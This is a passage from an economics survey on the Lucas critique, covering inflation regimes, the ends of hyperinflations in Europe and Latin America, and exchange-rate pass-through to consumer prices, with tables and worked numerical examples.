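Hendry allows that people may change their forecasting method when inflation changes its character, for example when it stops fluctuating around a steady rate and begins to drift. This is a large exception for high-inflation economies. Lucas expected people to respond predictably only to policy changes that the government had explained and they had understood. If a new policy emerges from a series of unexplained decisions, people discover it gradually, and the coefficients drift in a way that nobody can forecast far ahead.

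Bayes' rule can be used to calculate how fast people learn. The odds that a new rule is in force equal the previous odds multiplied by how much more likely the latest inflation figure is under the new rule than under the old. Suppose workers initially think there is a 10% chance that the central bank has moved to the rule with γ = 1% and ρ = 0.2. Inflation was 5% last month and is 2% this month. For this month, the old rule implied 5% and the new one 1.8%. If the monthly shocks are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 point, the probability of the new rule rises to 91%, compared with 25% if the standard deviation is 2 points.

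They learn even less from the next month. After inflation of 2%, the old rule implies 2.6% and the new one 1.2%. The two figures are close because low inflation tends to persist under the old rule too. In a volatile economy, a genuine reform can therefore be hard to tell from a chance run of low inflation for months.

The odds people initially assign to each regime also matter. According to *Inflation Regimes and Inflation Expectations*, people judge which regimes are possible from many decades of experience, which may explain why long-term bond yields include a larger inflation premium in countries with a long history of inflation. A credible commitment can still change expectations quickly. Bullard (2022) recalls Thomas Sargent's argument that several hyperinflations ended this way.

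### Small and large policy moves

People who think a government may change its policy rule will allow for that possibility beforehand. Lucas's thought experiment instead compared one permanent rule with another, as if people had considered a change impossible until it happened. Christopher Sims and several other economists pointed out this inconsistency, and Grossman notes in *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy* that it exposes Lucas's own method of evaluating policy to his critique.

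Leeper and Zha (2003), in *Modest policy interventions*, built a model without this flaw. Money growth switches at random between a low and a high regime, and people cannot see which one is in force, so they infer it from past money growth by Bayes' rule. Leeper and Zha then had the central bank create more money than usual while the low regime continued, and separated the ordinary effects of the extra money from those of changed beliefs. They call an intervention modest if its ordinary effects are well within two standard deviations of what people are used to.

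The table gives the effect of changed beliefs on output after four years, in standard deviations of policy's ordinary effects. The shocks are also in standard deviations.

| Extra money growth | Average annual money growth in the two regimes | Effect of changed beliefs on output |
|---|---|---|
| Shocks of 0.67 for 48 months | 3% and 13% | −3.50 |
| Shocks of 0.33 for 48 months | 3% and 13% | −0.63 |
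| Shocks of 8 for 4 months | 3% and 13% | −0.17 |
| Shocks of 0.67 for 48 months, high regime usually lasts 1 year instead of 10 | 3% and 13% | −1.20 |
| Shocks of 0.67 for 48 months | 6.4% and 9.4% | −0.06 |

Small, persistent shocks had much larger effects than large, brief ones. A four-month monetary expansion convinced people almost at once that the regime had changed, but they changed their minds when it stopped. Four years of slightly loose policy reduced their confidence in the low regime from 98% to 4%. The price level responded less than output, by 0.86 standard deviations in the first row. In the last row, where the regimes resemble periods of American history, beliefs did not change. Leeper and Zha concluded that many of the decisions the Federal Reserve routinely considers are modest, and that a model with fixed coefficients can predict their effects.

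This reassurance doesn't carry over easily to high-inflation countries. Leeper and Zha treated a gap of 10 percentage points a year between regimes as extreme. In Argentina, D'Amato and Garegnani estimated average inflation of 19.3% a month between 1982 and 1991, which includes the hyperinflation, and 2.4% a month afterwards. Governments that finance deficits by printing money also tend to do so for years, and this pattern changed beliefs most in the simulations. Large monthly shocks have the opposite effect because they make the regimes harder to tell apart.

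### Why tests find so few changes

If the critique matters in practice, coefficients should change when policy rules do. Ericsson and Irons (1995), in *The Lucas Critique in Practice*, collected every article in the Social Science Citation Index that cited Lucas's essay and found "virtually no evidence" that this happens. Many of the studies tested for super exogeneity by first establishing that the process behind a policy variable had changed, and then checking whether the coefficients of, say, a money demand equation had changed too. Ericsson and Irons ran such a test on British money demand and found evidence against the critique.

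The replies concern the power of the tests, meaning their chance of detecting a real change. Lindé (2001), in *Testing for the Lucas Critique*, simulated an economy in which the critique holds by construction. In samples of realistic length, the super exogeneity test could not detect it.

In *The Lucas Critique and the Stability of Empirical Models*, Lubik and Surico (2006) found that tests can miss changes in a model's coefficients partly because the variance of its errors changes too. They simulated 82 quarters in which the central bank raised interest rates by only 0.4 points for each extra point of inflation, followed by 61 quarters with a much stronger response. The new rule alone cut the standard deviation of inflation by 67% and its persistence by 58%. Yet the Chow test, a standard test for changed coefficients, detected the break in the inflation and output equations in no more than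 10% of the simulated samples. The test assumes that the errors have the same variance in both periods, and here they did not. Allowing for the change in variance made detection about five times as likely, and on actual American data it reversed the earlier finding that the coefficients were stable.

The simulated policy change was unusually drastic, however. When interest rates respond too weakly to inflation, expectations of higher inflation can become self-fulfilling, and the new rule made the response strong enough to prevent this. Changing from one strong response to another had much smaller effects.

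Hendry rejects the Lucas critique as an explanation of forecast failure, but he also finds that the tests have little power. He simulated a two-variable VAR with 120 observations and changed the sign of almost every slope coefficient halfway through, while keeping the means constant. Tests detected the break less than 25% of the time. On this evidence, Ericsson and Irons's survey does not establish that changes in coefficients are rare, because the tests could have missed them.

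The usual remedy is to build models from the decisions of forward-looking people, so that the parameters survive a change of policy, but in practice they may not. In 1999 Estrella and Fuhrer tested several such models across American monetary regimes, and some appeared less stable than backward-looking equations that also fitted the data better. This counts against those particular models, because including expectations does not make a model stable if it describes them wrongly.

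### Persistence across Argentine regimes

Regime changes should be easier to detect where they are larger, and a single inflation series for Argentina includes several. D'Amato and Garegnani found three breaks in mean inflation in monthly data for 1961–2006. They associate the first, in November 1974, with the price explosion of 1975, known as the Rodrigazo, and the second, in June 1982, with the debt crisis. The third came in April 1991, when the government adopted Convertibility, a law that fixed the peso to the dollar.

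They then measured persistence around a mean that could change between periods. The table leaves out the Rodrigazo, the hyperinflation and its aftermath, which they treat as temporary episodes. The last two estimates come from a separate analysis of 1993–2006.

| Period | Policy | Persistence |
|---|---|---|
| Jan 1961 – May 1975 | Repeated devaluations | 0.28 |
| Jun 1976 – Dec 1979 | Large budget deficits, with a crawling peg towards the end | 0.39 |
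| Jan 1980 – Mar 1989 | Deficits financed by creating money | 0.93 |
| Jan 1993 – Dec 2001 | Convertibility | 0.15 |
| Jan 2002 – Dec 2006 | Managed float | 0.27 |

With persistence of 0.93, a shock that raises monthly inflation by 10 points still adds 4.2 points a year later. With persistence of 0.15, it adds only 0.2 points after two months. A forecaster who used the 1980s equation during Convertibility would therefore have expected price shocks to last much longer than they did.

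The pattern fits the money-growth example. A government that prints money to pay for a lasting deficit makes money growth persistent, which makes inflation persistent too. A currency board such as Convertibility largely removes the government's control over money creation. High inflation alone does not explain the figures, because persistence was only 0.39 in the late 1970s, when prices rose by almost 8% a month.

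But the evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. Only the breaks of April 1991 and January 2002 coincide with the announcement of a new rule. The others coincide with crises, which may have led to new rules or merely to several years of adverse shocks. When D'Amato and Garegnani let persistence change along with the mean, the last break moved from April 1991 to July 1989, during the hyperinflation and well before Convertibility. They also chose the periods after looking at the data, which accounts for some of the difference between regimes.

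As in the full sample, the persistence estimate depends heavily on the assumed mean. For 1993–2006 as a whole, it is 0.70 with a constant mean and 0.18 with a changing one. The increase from 0.15 to 0.27 after Convertibility is small compared with that gap. The contrast between the 1980s and the periods on either side is much more convincing, but it cannot show that Argentines changed how they formed expectations, because more persistent money growth would have produced the same contrast even if they had not.

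### Choosing a policy and forecasting inflation

A model can be misleading about policy and still forecast well. Suppose output exceeds its normal level by b percent for each point of unexpected inflation. Under the money-growth rule above, expected inflation is (1 − ρ)γ + ρπ(t−1), so the gap between output and its normal level is:

bπ(t) − bρπ(t−1) − b(1 − ρ)γ

With b = 0.5 and ρ = 0.8, the coefficients on current and past inflation are 0.5 and −0.4. An adviser who adds them up will conclude that a permanent 10-point rise in inflation raises output permanently by 1%. The long-run gain is actually zero, because people come to expect the higher inflation. Lucas used a version of this calculation to argue against economists of his day who believed in a lasting trade-off between inflation and unemployment. But the equation predicts output as well as any other as long as the old policy rule stays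 in force.

Lucas thought his critique was "of only occasional significance" to short-term forecasters. He noted that they re-estimated their equations often and adjusted the intercepts when recent errors all had the same sign, and that their record was good. He warned that this success was no evidence for the models' long-run policy simulations. But some policy changes alter behaviour at once, leaving forecasters no time to adjust. For example, an income tax surcharge that everyone knows to be temporary immediately raises the share of after-tax income that people spend.

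A model can also forecast badly and still be useful for policy. Hendry points out that an unrelated shift in the mean may ruin a model's forecasts even if the model still correctly describes how the economy responds to interest rates. For the same reason, he denies that forecast failure is evidence for the Lucas critique, though he concedes that changed responses may cause forecast failure indirectly, by shifting the mean. Shifts in the mean are harder to separate from changes in responses under high inflation, where one decision about how to finance a deficit can change both average money growth and its persistence.

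He advises keeping separate models for forecasting and policy analysis and, when policy changes, adding the response predicted by the policy model to a purely statistical forecast. This requires an estimate of the response under the new rule. Lucas thought such estimates possible when the government explains the rule, people understand it, and past data show how behaviour has varied under different rules. A country that adopts a rule for the first time has no such data, so its forecasters have to rely on evidence from other countries.

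## Hyperinflations and sudden stabilisations

Past hyperinflations are one source of such evidence and the most severe test of a stable-parameter model. Prices accelerate for months or years in a way that a simple equation can describe, then stop rising within weeks. A forecaster needs to know whether anything observable at the time distinguishes a lasting stop from a pause.

### Cagan's two equations

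In *The Monetary Dynamics of Hyperinflation* (1956), Cagan studied seven hyperinflations that took place between 1921 and 1946. Money loses value at the rate of inflation, so people hold less of it when they expect prices to rise faster. With M for the money stock, P for the price level and E for expected monthly inflation, his first equation is:

ln(M/P) = c − aE

M/P is the purchasing power of all the money in circulation, which economists call real balances. The second equation describes how expectations adapt to actual inflation, π:

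dE/dt = b(π − E)

In Cagan's model of hyperinflation, when inflation exceeds what people expected, they raise their expectation by a fraction b of the gap. Expected inflation is therefore an average of past inflation in which recent months weigh most. People hold smaller real money balances when they expect higher inflation, and a measures how strongly they respond. Both a and b stay constant throughout an episode. Cagan estimated a at 5.5 for Germany, so a rise of 10 percentage points in expected monthly inflation reduces real balances by about 42%.

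These equations also show when inflation feeds on itself. Suppose the money stock grows at a constant rate g. Real balances then grow at g − π, and by the first equation they also grow at −a × dE/dt. Setting the two equal and using the second equation gives:

dE/dt = b(g − E) / (1 − ab)

Expected inflation settles at the rate of money growth if ab is below one, but any gap between the two widens if ab is above one. In the second case, each extra point of inflation makes people spend their money so much faster that it adds more than another point to inflation, even though the government doesn't print money any faster.

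| Episode | a | b | ab | Inflation that maximises revenue from printing money (% a month) | Actual average inflation (% a month) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austria, 1921–22 | 8.5 | 0.05 | 0.43 | 12 | 47 |
| Germany, 1922–23 | 5.5 | 0.20 | 1.09 | 20 | 322 |
| Greece, 1943–44 | 4.1 | 0.15 | 0.61 | 28 | 365 |
| Hungary, 1923–24 | 8.7 | 0.10 | 0.87 | 12 | 46 |
| Hungary, 1945–46 | 3.6 | 0.15 | 0.54 | 32 | 19,800 |
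| Poland, 1923–24 | 2.3 | 0.30 | 0.69 | 54 | 81 |
| Russia, 1921–24 | 3.1 | 0.35 | 1.07 | 39 | 57 |

Five episodes have a product below one, and Germany and Russia have products only just above it. Cagan concluded that governments had driven these inflations by printing money ever faster. But his stability condition depends on his assumptions. Peel (1979), in *On dynamic stability in monetary models which incorporate short- and long-run expectations*, found that the condition no longer determines stability if money demand depends on long-run expected inflation. Kiguel (1989) showed that a government seeking too much revenue from printing money can set off a hyperinflation even when people foresee inflation perfectly, provided the money market adjusts slowly.

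Cagan's equation for money demand was already failing before the German hyperinflation ended. He left August to November 1923 out of his German estimates, and in those months people held more money than the equation predicted, probably because they expected a reform. Economists still cite his work, as BSI Economics' *The dynamics of hyperinflation* does, as proof that the demand for money can remain stable in chaotic conditions.

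The last two columns of the table raise another doubt. A government that prints money faster than the revenue-maximising rate, which depends only on *a*, raises less revenue, yet all seven did so on average. Sargent (1976), in *The Demand for Money During Hyperinflations Under Rational Expectations*, questioned the estimates of *a*. He showed that the data cannot determine *a* without an assumption about how shocks to money demand and money supply are related. Under the most neutral assumption, that they are unrelated, the estimates were very imprecise.

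### When extrapolation is rational

People who form expectations as Cagan assumed will underestimate inflation for as long as it accelerates, which seems irrational. Sargent and Wallace (1973), in *Rational expectations and the dynamics of hyperinflation*, worked out conditions under which the adaptive rule is nevertheless the best available forecast. In Sargent's later restatement, two conditions are sufficient. Shocks to money demand have to be permanent, and money growth has to follow the rule:

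money growth = expected inflation + random shock

In a rough model of a government that pays for fixed real spending by printing money, people hold less money when they expect more inflation, prices rise, and the government has to print faster to buy the same goods. Inflation then has no equilibrium mean to return to. Each month's surprise is partly permanent and partly temporary, so the best forecast moves a fixed fraction of the way towards the latest figure, as Cagan assumed. Past money growth adds nothing to a forecast that already uses past inflation, because the government is responding to the same expectations as everyone else. In 1923, German officials likewise insisted that they were printing money only to keep up with prices.

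The adaptive rule is thus rational only under one policy regime, as QuantEcon's *Demand for Money during Hyperinflations under Rational Expectations* stresses. If the government stops printing money to finance itself, people have good reason to stop extrapolating from past inflation, even though doing so worked well the month before.

### The end of four hyperinflations

Sargent tested this idea in *The Ends of Four Big Inflations* (1982), using the histories of Austria, Hungary, Poland and Germany. The table below uses the price indices he collected. For each country, it starts from the last month in which prices rose by more than 50% and compares the price level three months later with a last-value forecast, which assumes that inflation continues at that month's rate.

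| Country | Last month above 50% | Inflation that month (%) | Inflation the next month (%) | Forecast price level after three months | Actual price level after three months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | September 1922 | 82 | −8 | 602 | 87 |
| Germany | December 1923 | 74 | −7 | 525 | 96 |
| Poland | January 1924 | 70 | 3 | 493 | 100 |
| Hungary | February 1924 | 79 | 13 | 576 | 123 |

*Price levels: last month above 50% = 100.*

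The forecasts are too high by a factor of 4.7 to 7. Because the German figures are monthly averages, they show the inflation ending slightly after 20 November, when the government stabilised the mark.

Forecasts that adapt to new data adjust only gradually to a sudden stabilisation. If a forecaster in Poland had expected monthly inflation of 70% at the end of January 1924 and updated that forecast using Cagan's rule, with Cagan's estimate of b for Poland, the forecast for the next month would still have been about 24% after three months of stable prices. A forecast based on money growth would have failed too. Austria's note circulation rose roughly sixfold between August 1922 and the end of 1924, while prices only doubled, with nearly all of the increase in the first month. People who no longer expected inflation wanted to hold money again, so the central bank could issue far more of it without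 pushing up prices.

Sargent attributed the sudden end of these hyperinflations to changes of policy regime. Each government set up a central bank that the law barred from financing deficits, and took visible steps to balance its budget. QuantEcon's *A Monetarist Theory of Price Levels* gives a simple version of the theory, in which a persistent inflation starts when a government begins to finance deficits with new money and ends when it stops doing so.

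The economist Marshall Steinbaum, quoted in Equitable Growth's *Morning Must-Read*, called Sargent's essay "terrible history and questionable economics". Sargent argued that a credible change of regime can end inflation with much smaller losses of output and employment than standard models of the time implied. Elmus Wicker replied in 1986 that unemployment rose sharply in Austria, Hungary and Poland after their stabilisations. His finding is consistent with a rapid disinflation, but it weakens the claim that people simply believed the reforms, since output should have fallen less if firms and workers had fully adjusted their expectations.

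It is harder to establish which reform stopped the inflation. Writing in 1985 about Germany, Rudiger Dornbusch stressed the fixed exchange rate and tight credit. Price stability may also have caused part of the improvement in the budget. If taxpayers pay two months after the assessment and prices rise 50% a month, the government receives only 44% of the intended value, but it receives the full value as soon as inflation stops. A deficit measured during a hyperinflation therefore overstates the fiscal reform a country needs, and a smaller deficit afterwards is weak evidence that the reform came first. Cochrane nevertheless argues that the ends of hyperinflations support the fiscal view, and warns that a purely monetary stabilisation of a future American inflation would fail.

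Even among these four successes, Poland's was incomplete. The zloty, introduced in 1924, had lost about 40% of its dollar value by the time the government stabilised it again in 1926–27.

### Lasting and temporary stabilisations

Governments in Israel and Latin America tried to stop very high inflation several times in the 1980s and 1990s. The table uses official consumer prices to compare two programmes that lasted with two that failed.

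| Programme | Last high month (%) | Average of the next three months (% a month) | Average of the next calendar year (% a month) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel, July 1985 | 27.5 (July) | 3.9 | 1.5 |
| Brazil, Real Plan, July 1994 | 47.4 (June) | 3.4 | 1.7 |
| Argentina, Austral Plan, June 1985 | 30.5 (June) | 3.8 | 5.1 |
| Brazil, Cruzado Plan, February 1986 | 12.7 (February) | 2.3 | 13.6 |

Inflation in the first three months did not predict which plans would fail. The Cruzado Plan, which failed most completely, had the lowest inflation of the four over that period. Israel had just made an unsuccessful attempt of its own, through an agreement between the government, unions and employers to hold down wages and prices. Monthly inflation fell from 24% in October 1984 to about 4% in December, but was back at 19% by April.

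All four programmes tried to break the link between past and future inflation. Israel, Argentina and, in 1986, Brazil froze prices. Under the Real Plan, which had no freeze, Brazilians quoted prices and wages for four months in a unit that kept pace with the dollar, and the government then made this unit the new currency.

The fiscal measures were more informative. In 1985 Israel cut its budget deficit from more than 10% of GDP to near balance within about a year, helped by $1.5 billion in emergency aid from the United States. The Cruzado Plan left Brazil's deficit largely untouched. But the budget balance was still an unreliable guide. Brazil's budget worsened after 1994, but the government covered the gap by borrowing instead of printing money. Forecasters needed to know how the government would finance its deficits over the following years, and in the first months they had only its promises.

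The record of earlier plans is of some help to forecasters. None of the five Brazilian shock plans that Cati, Garcia and Perron studied had worked for more than eight months. Suppose that in July 1994 a forecaster gave the Real Plan a one in six chance of lasting, and believed that half of all temporary plans collapse within six months. By January 1995, low inflation would have raised the probability to only 29%. After nine months, longer than any of the five had lasted, the forecaster would have been almost certain that the plan would last. But that conclusion assumes that a new failure will resemble the old ones, and Argentina's Convertibility plan held for more than ten years before it collapsed.

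### Hyperinflations that start from within

The regime changes described so far came from government decisions, but in Argentina between 1982 and 1990, inflation exploded without any comparable change in the deficit. Seigniorage, the revenue from printing money, ranged from 2% to 8% of GDP, while inflation ranged from almost zero to 300% a quarter. Seigniorage before the explosion of late 1989 was about the same as in the second quarter of 1984, when inflation was around 60% a quarter. In *A Monetary-Fiscal Theory of Sudden Inflations*, Bassetto and Miller describe this as a general pattern in which inflation usually responds little to deficits until a sudden, unpredictable crisis.

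The Argentine figures come from Marcet and Nicolini (2001), in *Recurrent Hyperinflations and Learning*, which appeared in the *American Economic Review* in 2003. Their explanation keeps Cagan's idea that money demand falls with expected inflation, and adds a government that covers a randomly varying deficit with new money. Let B be the factor by which people expect prices to rise in a month, so that B = 1.5 means 50% inflation. Let d be seigniorage as a share of GDP. Inflation is then:

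P(t) / P(t−1) = [1 − γB(t−1)] / [1 − γB(t) − d(t)/φ]

The parameters γ and φ describe money demand, and Marcet and Nicolini set them at 0.4 and 0.37 to match features of Argentine data. With seigniorage at 4.9% of GDP and steady expectations, the formula gives:

| Expected inflation (% a month) | Actual inflation (% a month) |
|---|---|
| 60 | 58 |
| 75 | 79 |
| 100 | 196 |
| 110 | 480 |

When expected inflation is below a threshold of about 69%, actual inflation turns out lower than people expect, so expectations fall and the economy returns to a stable rate of about 48%. Above the threshold, inflation exceeds expectations, which then rise and push inflation higher still. A few unlucky months can push expectations above the threshold and start a hyperinflation even if average seigniorage is unchanged. At seigniorage of 4.3% of GDP, the stable rate is 33% and the threshold 88%, so expectations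 can rise much further above the stable rate before a hyperinflation starts.

How easily expectations cross the threshold depends on how people learn. In this model they revise their forecast each month by a fraction of the latest error:

new expectation = old expectation + weight × (latest inflation − old expectation)

While forecast errors are small, the weight on the latest inflation figure shrinks each month, as it would in a simple average of all past inflation. After an error of more than 10%, the weight returns to a fixed, higher value. The higher weight improves forecasts during a hyperinflation but also makes one more likely. Marcet and Nicolini accept only weights that come close to minimising people's errors in the economy those weights produce.

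If inflation would otherwise exceed 5,000% a month, the government fixes the exchange rate or lets it crawl. Inflation drops at once to its low stable rate, and the government holds the exchange rate until expected inflation is back below the threshold. Average seigniorage stays the same, so another run of bad luck can start the process again.

The model is very sensitive to the deficit. In ten-year simulations, hyperinflation never occurred when seigniorage averaged 4.3% of GDP. The probability of at least one hyperinflation was 84% at 4.5% and 97% at 4.9%. In a linear forecasting equation, moving from 4.3% to 4.5% would barely change the forecast.

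### What the estimates found

In Marcet and Nicolini's model, average deficits never change, so every stabilisation is temporary. Sargent, Williams and Zha (2008), in *The Conquest of South American Inflation*, let the average deficit and its volatility switch between hidden states. Inflation can then fall through a fundamental reform, in which the government moves to a state with lower money-financed deficits, or through a cosmetic reform, in which it resets inflation with a price freeze, a currency peg or a new currency but leaves deficits as they were. Sargent and his co-authors estimated the model on monthly inflation from 1957 to 2005 for Argentina, Bolivia, Chile and Peru, and from 1980 for Brazil.

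| Episode | Main cause of the surge | What ended it |
|---|---|---|
| Bolivia, 1982–86 | Larger deficits | Fundamental reform |
| Chile, 1971–78 | Volatile deficits, then runaway expectations | Less volatile deficits |
| Argentina, 1987–91 | Runaway expectations | Fundamental reform |
| Brazil, 1987–91 | Runaway expectations | Cosmetic reforms |
| Brazil, 1992–95 | Runaway expectations | Fundamental reform |
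| Peru, 1987–92 | Runaway expectations | Cosmetic reform |

Estimates of how quickly people learned varied widely. Bolivians corrected half of an error in their expectations in under three months, while Argentines took about two and a half years. Bolivian money demand was also much less sensitive to expected inflation, so the threshold was never reached and deficits explain the whole episode.

Peru contradicts the rule that a stabilisation lasts only if deficits fall. Prices rose almost fivefold in August 1990, 14% in September and then around 10% a month for some time, but according to the estimates, money-financed deficits did not fall until about 1994. The model explains this by allowing the reform to reset expectations as well as inflation, which brought expectations back below the threshold, whereas Brazil's earlier plans reset only inflation. A forecaster who watched only deficits would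 have wrongly expected Peru's 1990 stabilisation to fail, as Brazil's plan of the same year did.

These labels would have been less certain at the time. Sargent and his co-authors inferred the deficit states from inflation over the whole sample, because reliable monthly deficit data do not exist. Annual seigniorage figures broadly agree with the inferred states. Still, the model classifies Brazil's 1994 plan as fundamental partly because inflation stayed low for the next eleven years.

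Neither study properly tested its model's forecasts. Marcet and Nicolini compared people's forecasts with the best possible ones only inside their simulated economy. Sargent and his co-authors calculated one-month-ahead predictions for real countries, but they estimated the parameters on data up to 2005, so a prediction for 1989 uses data from the 1990s. They also compared the fit of their model with that of a Markov-switching autoregression, which switches between sets of coefficients that have no basis in economic theory. After a penalty for the number of parameters, their model fitted better in Peru and Chile and worse in Argentina, Brazil and, narrowly, Bolivia. It fitted better during the hyperinflations, while the autoregression did better in calmer months.

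The data also do not clearly require a theory of learning. Marcet and Nicolini (2005) modelled money growth as switching between regimes and found that rational expectations and learning both explained the joint behaviour of money and prices very well. How economists interpret a single episode can also depend on the learning rule they assume. When Sargent and his co-authors allowed Argentines to learn faster in periods of high deficits, the model fitted Argentina much better and identified a cosmetic reform in August 1989 that the original version had missed. Inflation reached its second-highest peak in March 1990.

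## Exchange-rate regimes and the response of prices to the currency

A fixed exchange rate helped end several of these inflations, and the collapse of a fixed rate has often set off a new one. When Argentina gave up its peg in January 2002, forecasters had to judge how much a falling peso would raise consumer prices, using ten years of data in which the peso had not moved against the dollar. Economists call this response pass-through and measure it as the percentage rise in consumer prices that follows a 1% fall in the currency over a stated horizon. One-year estimates range from under 0.05 to more than 1.

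### Estimating pass-through

Kohlscheen and Mehrotra (2026), in *What drives exchange rate pass-throughs?*, fitted the same equation to quarterly data for each of 98 economies. With d for depreciation and y for the output gap, the difference between actual and normal output, its core is:

π(t) = a + ρπ(t−1) + b·y(t) + k₀d(t) + k₁d(t−1) + k₂d(t−2) + k₃d(t−3) + k₄d(t−4) + error

One-year pass-through is the sum of the five k coefficients. Their averages across the economies are 0.064, 0.040, 0.007, 0.017 and 0.005, which add up to about 0.13. A 10% depreciation therefore raises prices by about 1.3% within a year, with nearly four-fifths of the increase in the first two quarters. The sum leaves out persistence, and dividing it by 1 − ρ, with ρ estimated at 0.31, gives a full effect of about 0.19.

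Many recent studies run a separate regression for each horizon h instead:

price rise from month t−1 to month t+h = a + βd(t) + controls + error

Here β also includes the effect of any further depreciation that usually follows. If a 10% fall in the currency typically grows to 15% within the year, β relates the whole rise in prices to the first 10%. Estimates from the two methods are therefore not strictly comparable.

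How a depreciation is measured also matters when it is large. If a currency loses half its value, the price of a dollar doubles, so the same depreciation can be expressed as a 50% fall in the currency, a 100% rise in the price of a dollar or a change of 69 log points. Most studies use logarithms. With a pass-through of 0.3, the logarithmic measure implies a 23% rise in consumer prices, while the other two imply 15% and 30%.

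### How a weaker currency raises prices

When a currency falls, imported goods cost more, and so do domestic goods made with imported parts or fuel. Carrière-Swallow, Firat and colleagues (2023) studied 46 economies since 1990 in *State-Dependent Exchange Rate Pass-Through* and found that a 10% fall against the dollar raised import prices by 7% within a month. Consumer prices rose by only 0.5% in the first month and 1.6% after a year, partly because shop prices also cover local wages, rent and transport.

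The currency in which exporters set their prices determines how much a depreciation raises import prices at the border. An American exporter who keeps the dollar price unchanged passes on all of the depreciation, while one who keeps the peso price unchanged accepts a lower margin. Exporters in other countries often price in dollars as well. Carrière-Swallow and colleagues estimated pass-through at over 0.2 where the share of imports invoiced in dollars was above the median, compared with 0.1 elsewhere. Pass-through was also higher in developing economies where people use the dollar more domestically.

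Wage indexation adds further rounds of price increases after a depreciation. Suppose imports make up 30% of costs and wages 70%. A 10% depreciation first raises prices by 3%. If wages then rise by half as much as prices in each round, prices go up by another 1.05%, then 0.37%, and eventually by a total of 4.6%. If wages fully match price rises, the total is 10%, so pass-through is complete even though imports are less than a third of costs.

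Expectations can have a similar effect without formal indexation, since firms that expect their costs and competitors' prices to rise will raise their own prices sooner. Carrière-Swallow and colleagues found that a 10% depreciation raised professional forecasters' expected inflation by 1.2 percentage points in emerging economies and 0.3 points in advanced ones.

### What a peg or a crawl conceals

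Under a strict peg the currency does not move, so its effect on prices cannot be estimated. A slow crawl gives only a little more information. The standard error of the pass-through coefficient is roughly the standard deviation of the unexplained part of inflation, divided by the product of the standard deviation of depreciation and the square root of the number of observations. If monthly inflation has an unexplained standard deviation of 0.5 points and the pace of the crawl varies by 0.2 points, five years of data give a standard error of 0.5 / (0.2 × √60), or 0.32. An estimate of 0.3 is compatible with anything from zero to 0.9. Under a float in which monthly depreciation varies by 3 points, the standard error would be 0.02.

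Some governments with a crawling peg devalue each month by the previous month's inflation, to keep the real exchange rate steady. Suppose inflation follows π(t) = a + 0.6π(t−1) + 0.3d(t), where π(t) is monthly inflation and d(t) is the devaluation that month. The rule sets d(t) = π(t−1), so the equation becomes π(t) = a + 0.9π(t−1). A forecaster with data only from this regime can estimate only the sum, 0.9, and so cannot tell how much of the persistence comes from the crawl and would disappear if the government abandoned it.

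Even a precise estimate of pass-through under a floating exchange rate may be a poor guide to how prices will respond when a peg ends, because firms care how long a depreciation will last. Changing prices is costly, so a firm that expects the currency to recover may leave them alone. Kohlscheen and Mehrotra found that pass-through was lowest in economies with moderately volatile currencies and higher where volatility was very low or very high. Their explanation is that firms under a peg see a rare devaluation as permanent and firms in economies with a very unstable currency expect further falls, while firms in a successful float can wait to see whether a depreciation lasts.

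Floating does not necessarily lower pass-through by itself. Ha, Stocker and Yilmazkuday (2019), in *Inflation and Exchange Rate Pass-Through*, found lower pass-through in countries that combined a flexible rate with a credible inflation target. López-Villavicencio and Pourroy, in *IT Countries*, tried to separate the two effects by matching countries that adopted targets with similar countries that did not. Targets reduced pass-through, and the reduction was larger the longer they had been in place, but flexible exchange rates made no noticeable difference. A country that floats because it has run out of reserves, and has no credible target, is unlikely to have the low pass-through of Chile or Australia.

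### Inflation and credibility

John Taylor's *Low inflation, pass-through, and the pricing power of firms* (2000) linked the decline in pass-through to the decline in inflation. Firms set prices for several periods ahead, so they respond more to cost increases that they expect to last, and cost increases last longer when inflation is high and persistent. Choudhri and Hakura tested this link in 71 countries from 1979 to 2000 in *Exchange Rate Pass-Through to Domestic Prices*. Average inflation explained differences in pass-through better than any other macroeconomic variable they tried.

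The Bundesbank's *The impact of exchange rate changes on domestic prices* (2025), which covers 36 OECD members from 2000 to mid-2024, supports Taylor's argument. The estimated effect of the exchange rate on prices differs between advanced and emerging economies, but the difference almost disappears when inflation is above 3% in both.

| Study | Group | Pass-through after one year |
|---|---|---|
| Kohlscheen and Mehrotra | Advanced economies | 0.08 |
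| | Emerging and developing economies | 0.17 |
| Carrière-Swallow and colleagues | Advanced economies | 0.08 |
| | Emerging economies | 0.30 |
| Bundesbank | Advanced economies | 0.11 |
| | Emerging economies | 0.21 |
| | All, inflation below 3% | Under 0.05 |
| | All, inflation above 3% | 0.24 |

"High inflation" in these studies begins far below the rates seen in countries such as Argentina. Carrière-Swallow and colleagues found a clear increase in pass-through only in the top quarter of their sample, where inflation exceeded 3.8%, and they dropped the most extreme price changes, which mostly came from hyperinflations or economic collapse. Kohlscheen and Mehrotra estimated that pass-through is about twice as high at 20% inflation as at 2%, but they warn against reading such associations as causal. Causation could also run the other way, since a country where depreciations raise prices strongly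 will tend to have higher inflation. Kohlscheen and Mehrotra also found higher pass-through in countries with large budget deficits, even after allowing for average inflation.

### Large depreciations, weak demand and controlled prices

Pass-through also rises with the size of the depreciation. In *Non-Linear Exchange Rate Pass-Through in Emerging Markets*, Caselli and Roitman (2016) studied 28 emerging economies and estimated it at 0.06 after one month when they assumed a constant response. It was 0.18 for depreciations of more than 10% and 0.25 for those of more than 20%. Prices respond more slowly when a currency recovers. Carrière-Swallow and colleagues found that the recovery did not offset the earlier rise in prices until about a year later, so a depreciation can raise inflation temporarily even if it is reversed.

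The evidence is mixed on whether weak demand reduces pass-through, as it should if firms that are struggling to sell can't easily raise prices. Carrière-Swallow and colleagues found that the response of consumer prices did not differ significantly between booms and slumps, but core prices, which exclude food and energy, responded more when demand was strong. Nogueira and León-Ledesma found higher pass-through in Mexico during periods of macroeconomic distress. They suggest that firms in a crisis have no incentive to absorb higher costs by accepting lower margins.

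Argentina in 2002 is the best-known case of low pass-through after a huge devaluation. The price of a dollar rose from 1 peso to about 3.4 by the end of the year, while consumer prices rose by 41%, so pass-through measured in logarithms was only 0.28. Output fell by more than a tenth, which fits the argument about demand, but the government had also frozen utility tariffs, and the country was coming out of a decade of very low inflation. A single episode cannot show how much each factor contributed.

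Price controls distort estimates of pass-through. If the government freezes a quarter of the basket and pass-through to the rest is 0.4, measured pass-through is 0.3. The frozen prices may jump a year later, when the currency is stable, and a regression will attribute that jump to something other than the depreciation.

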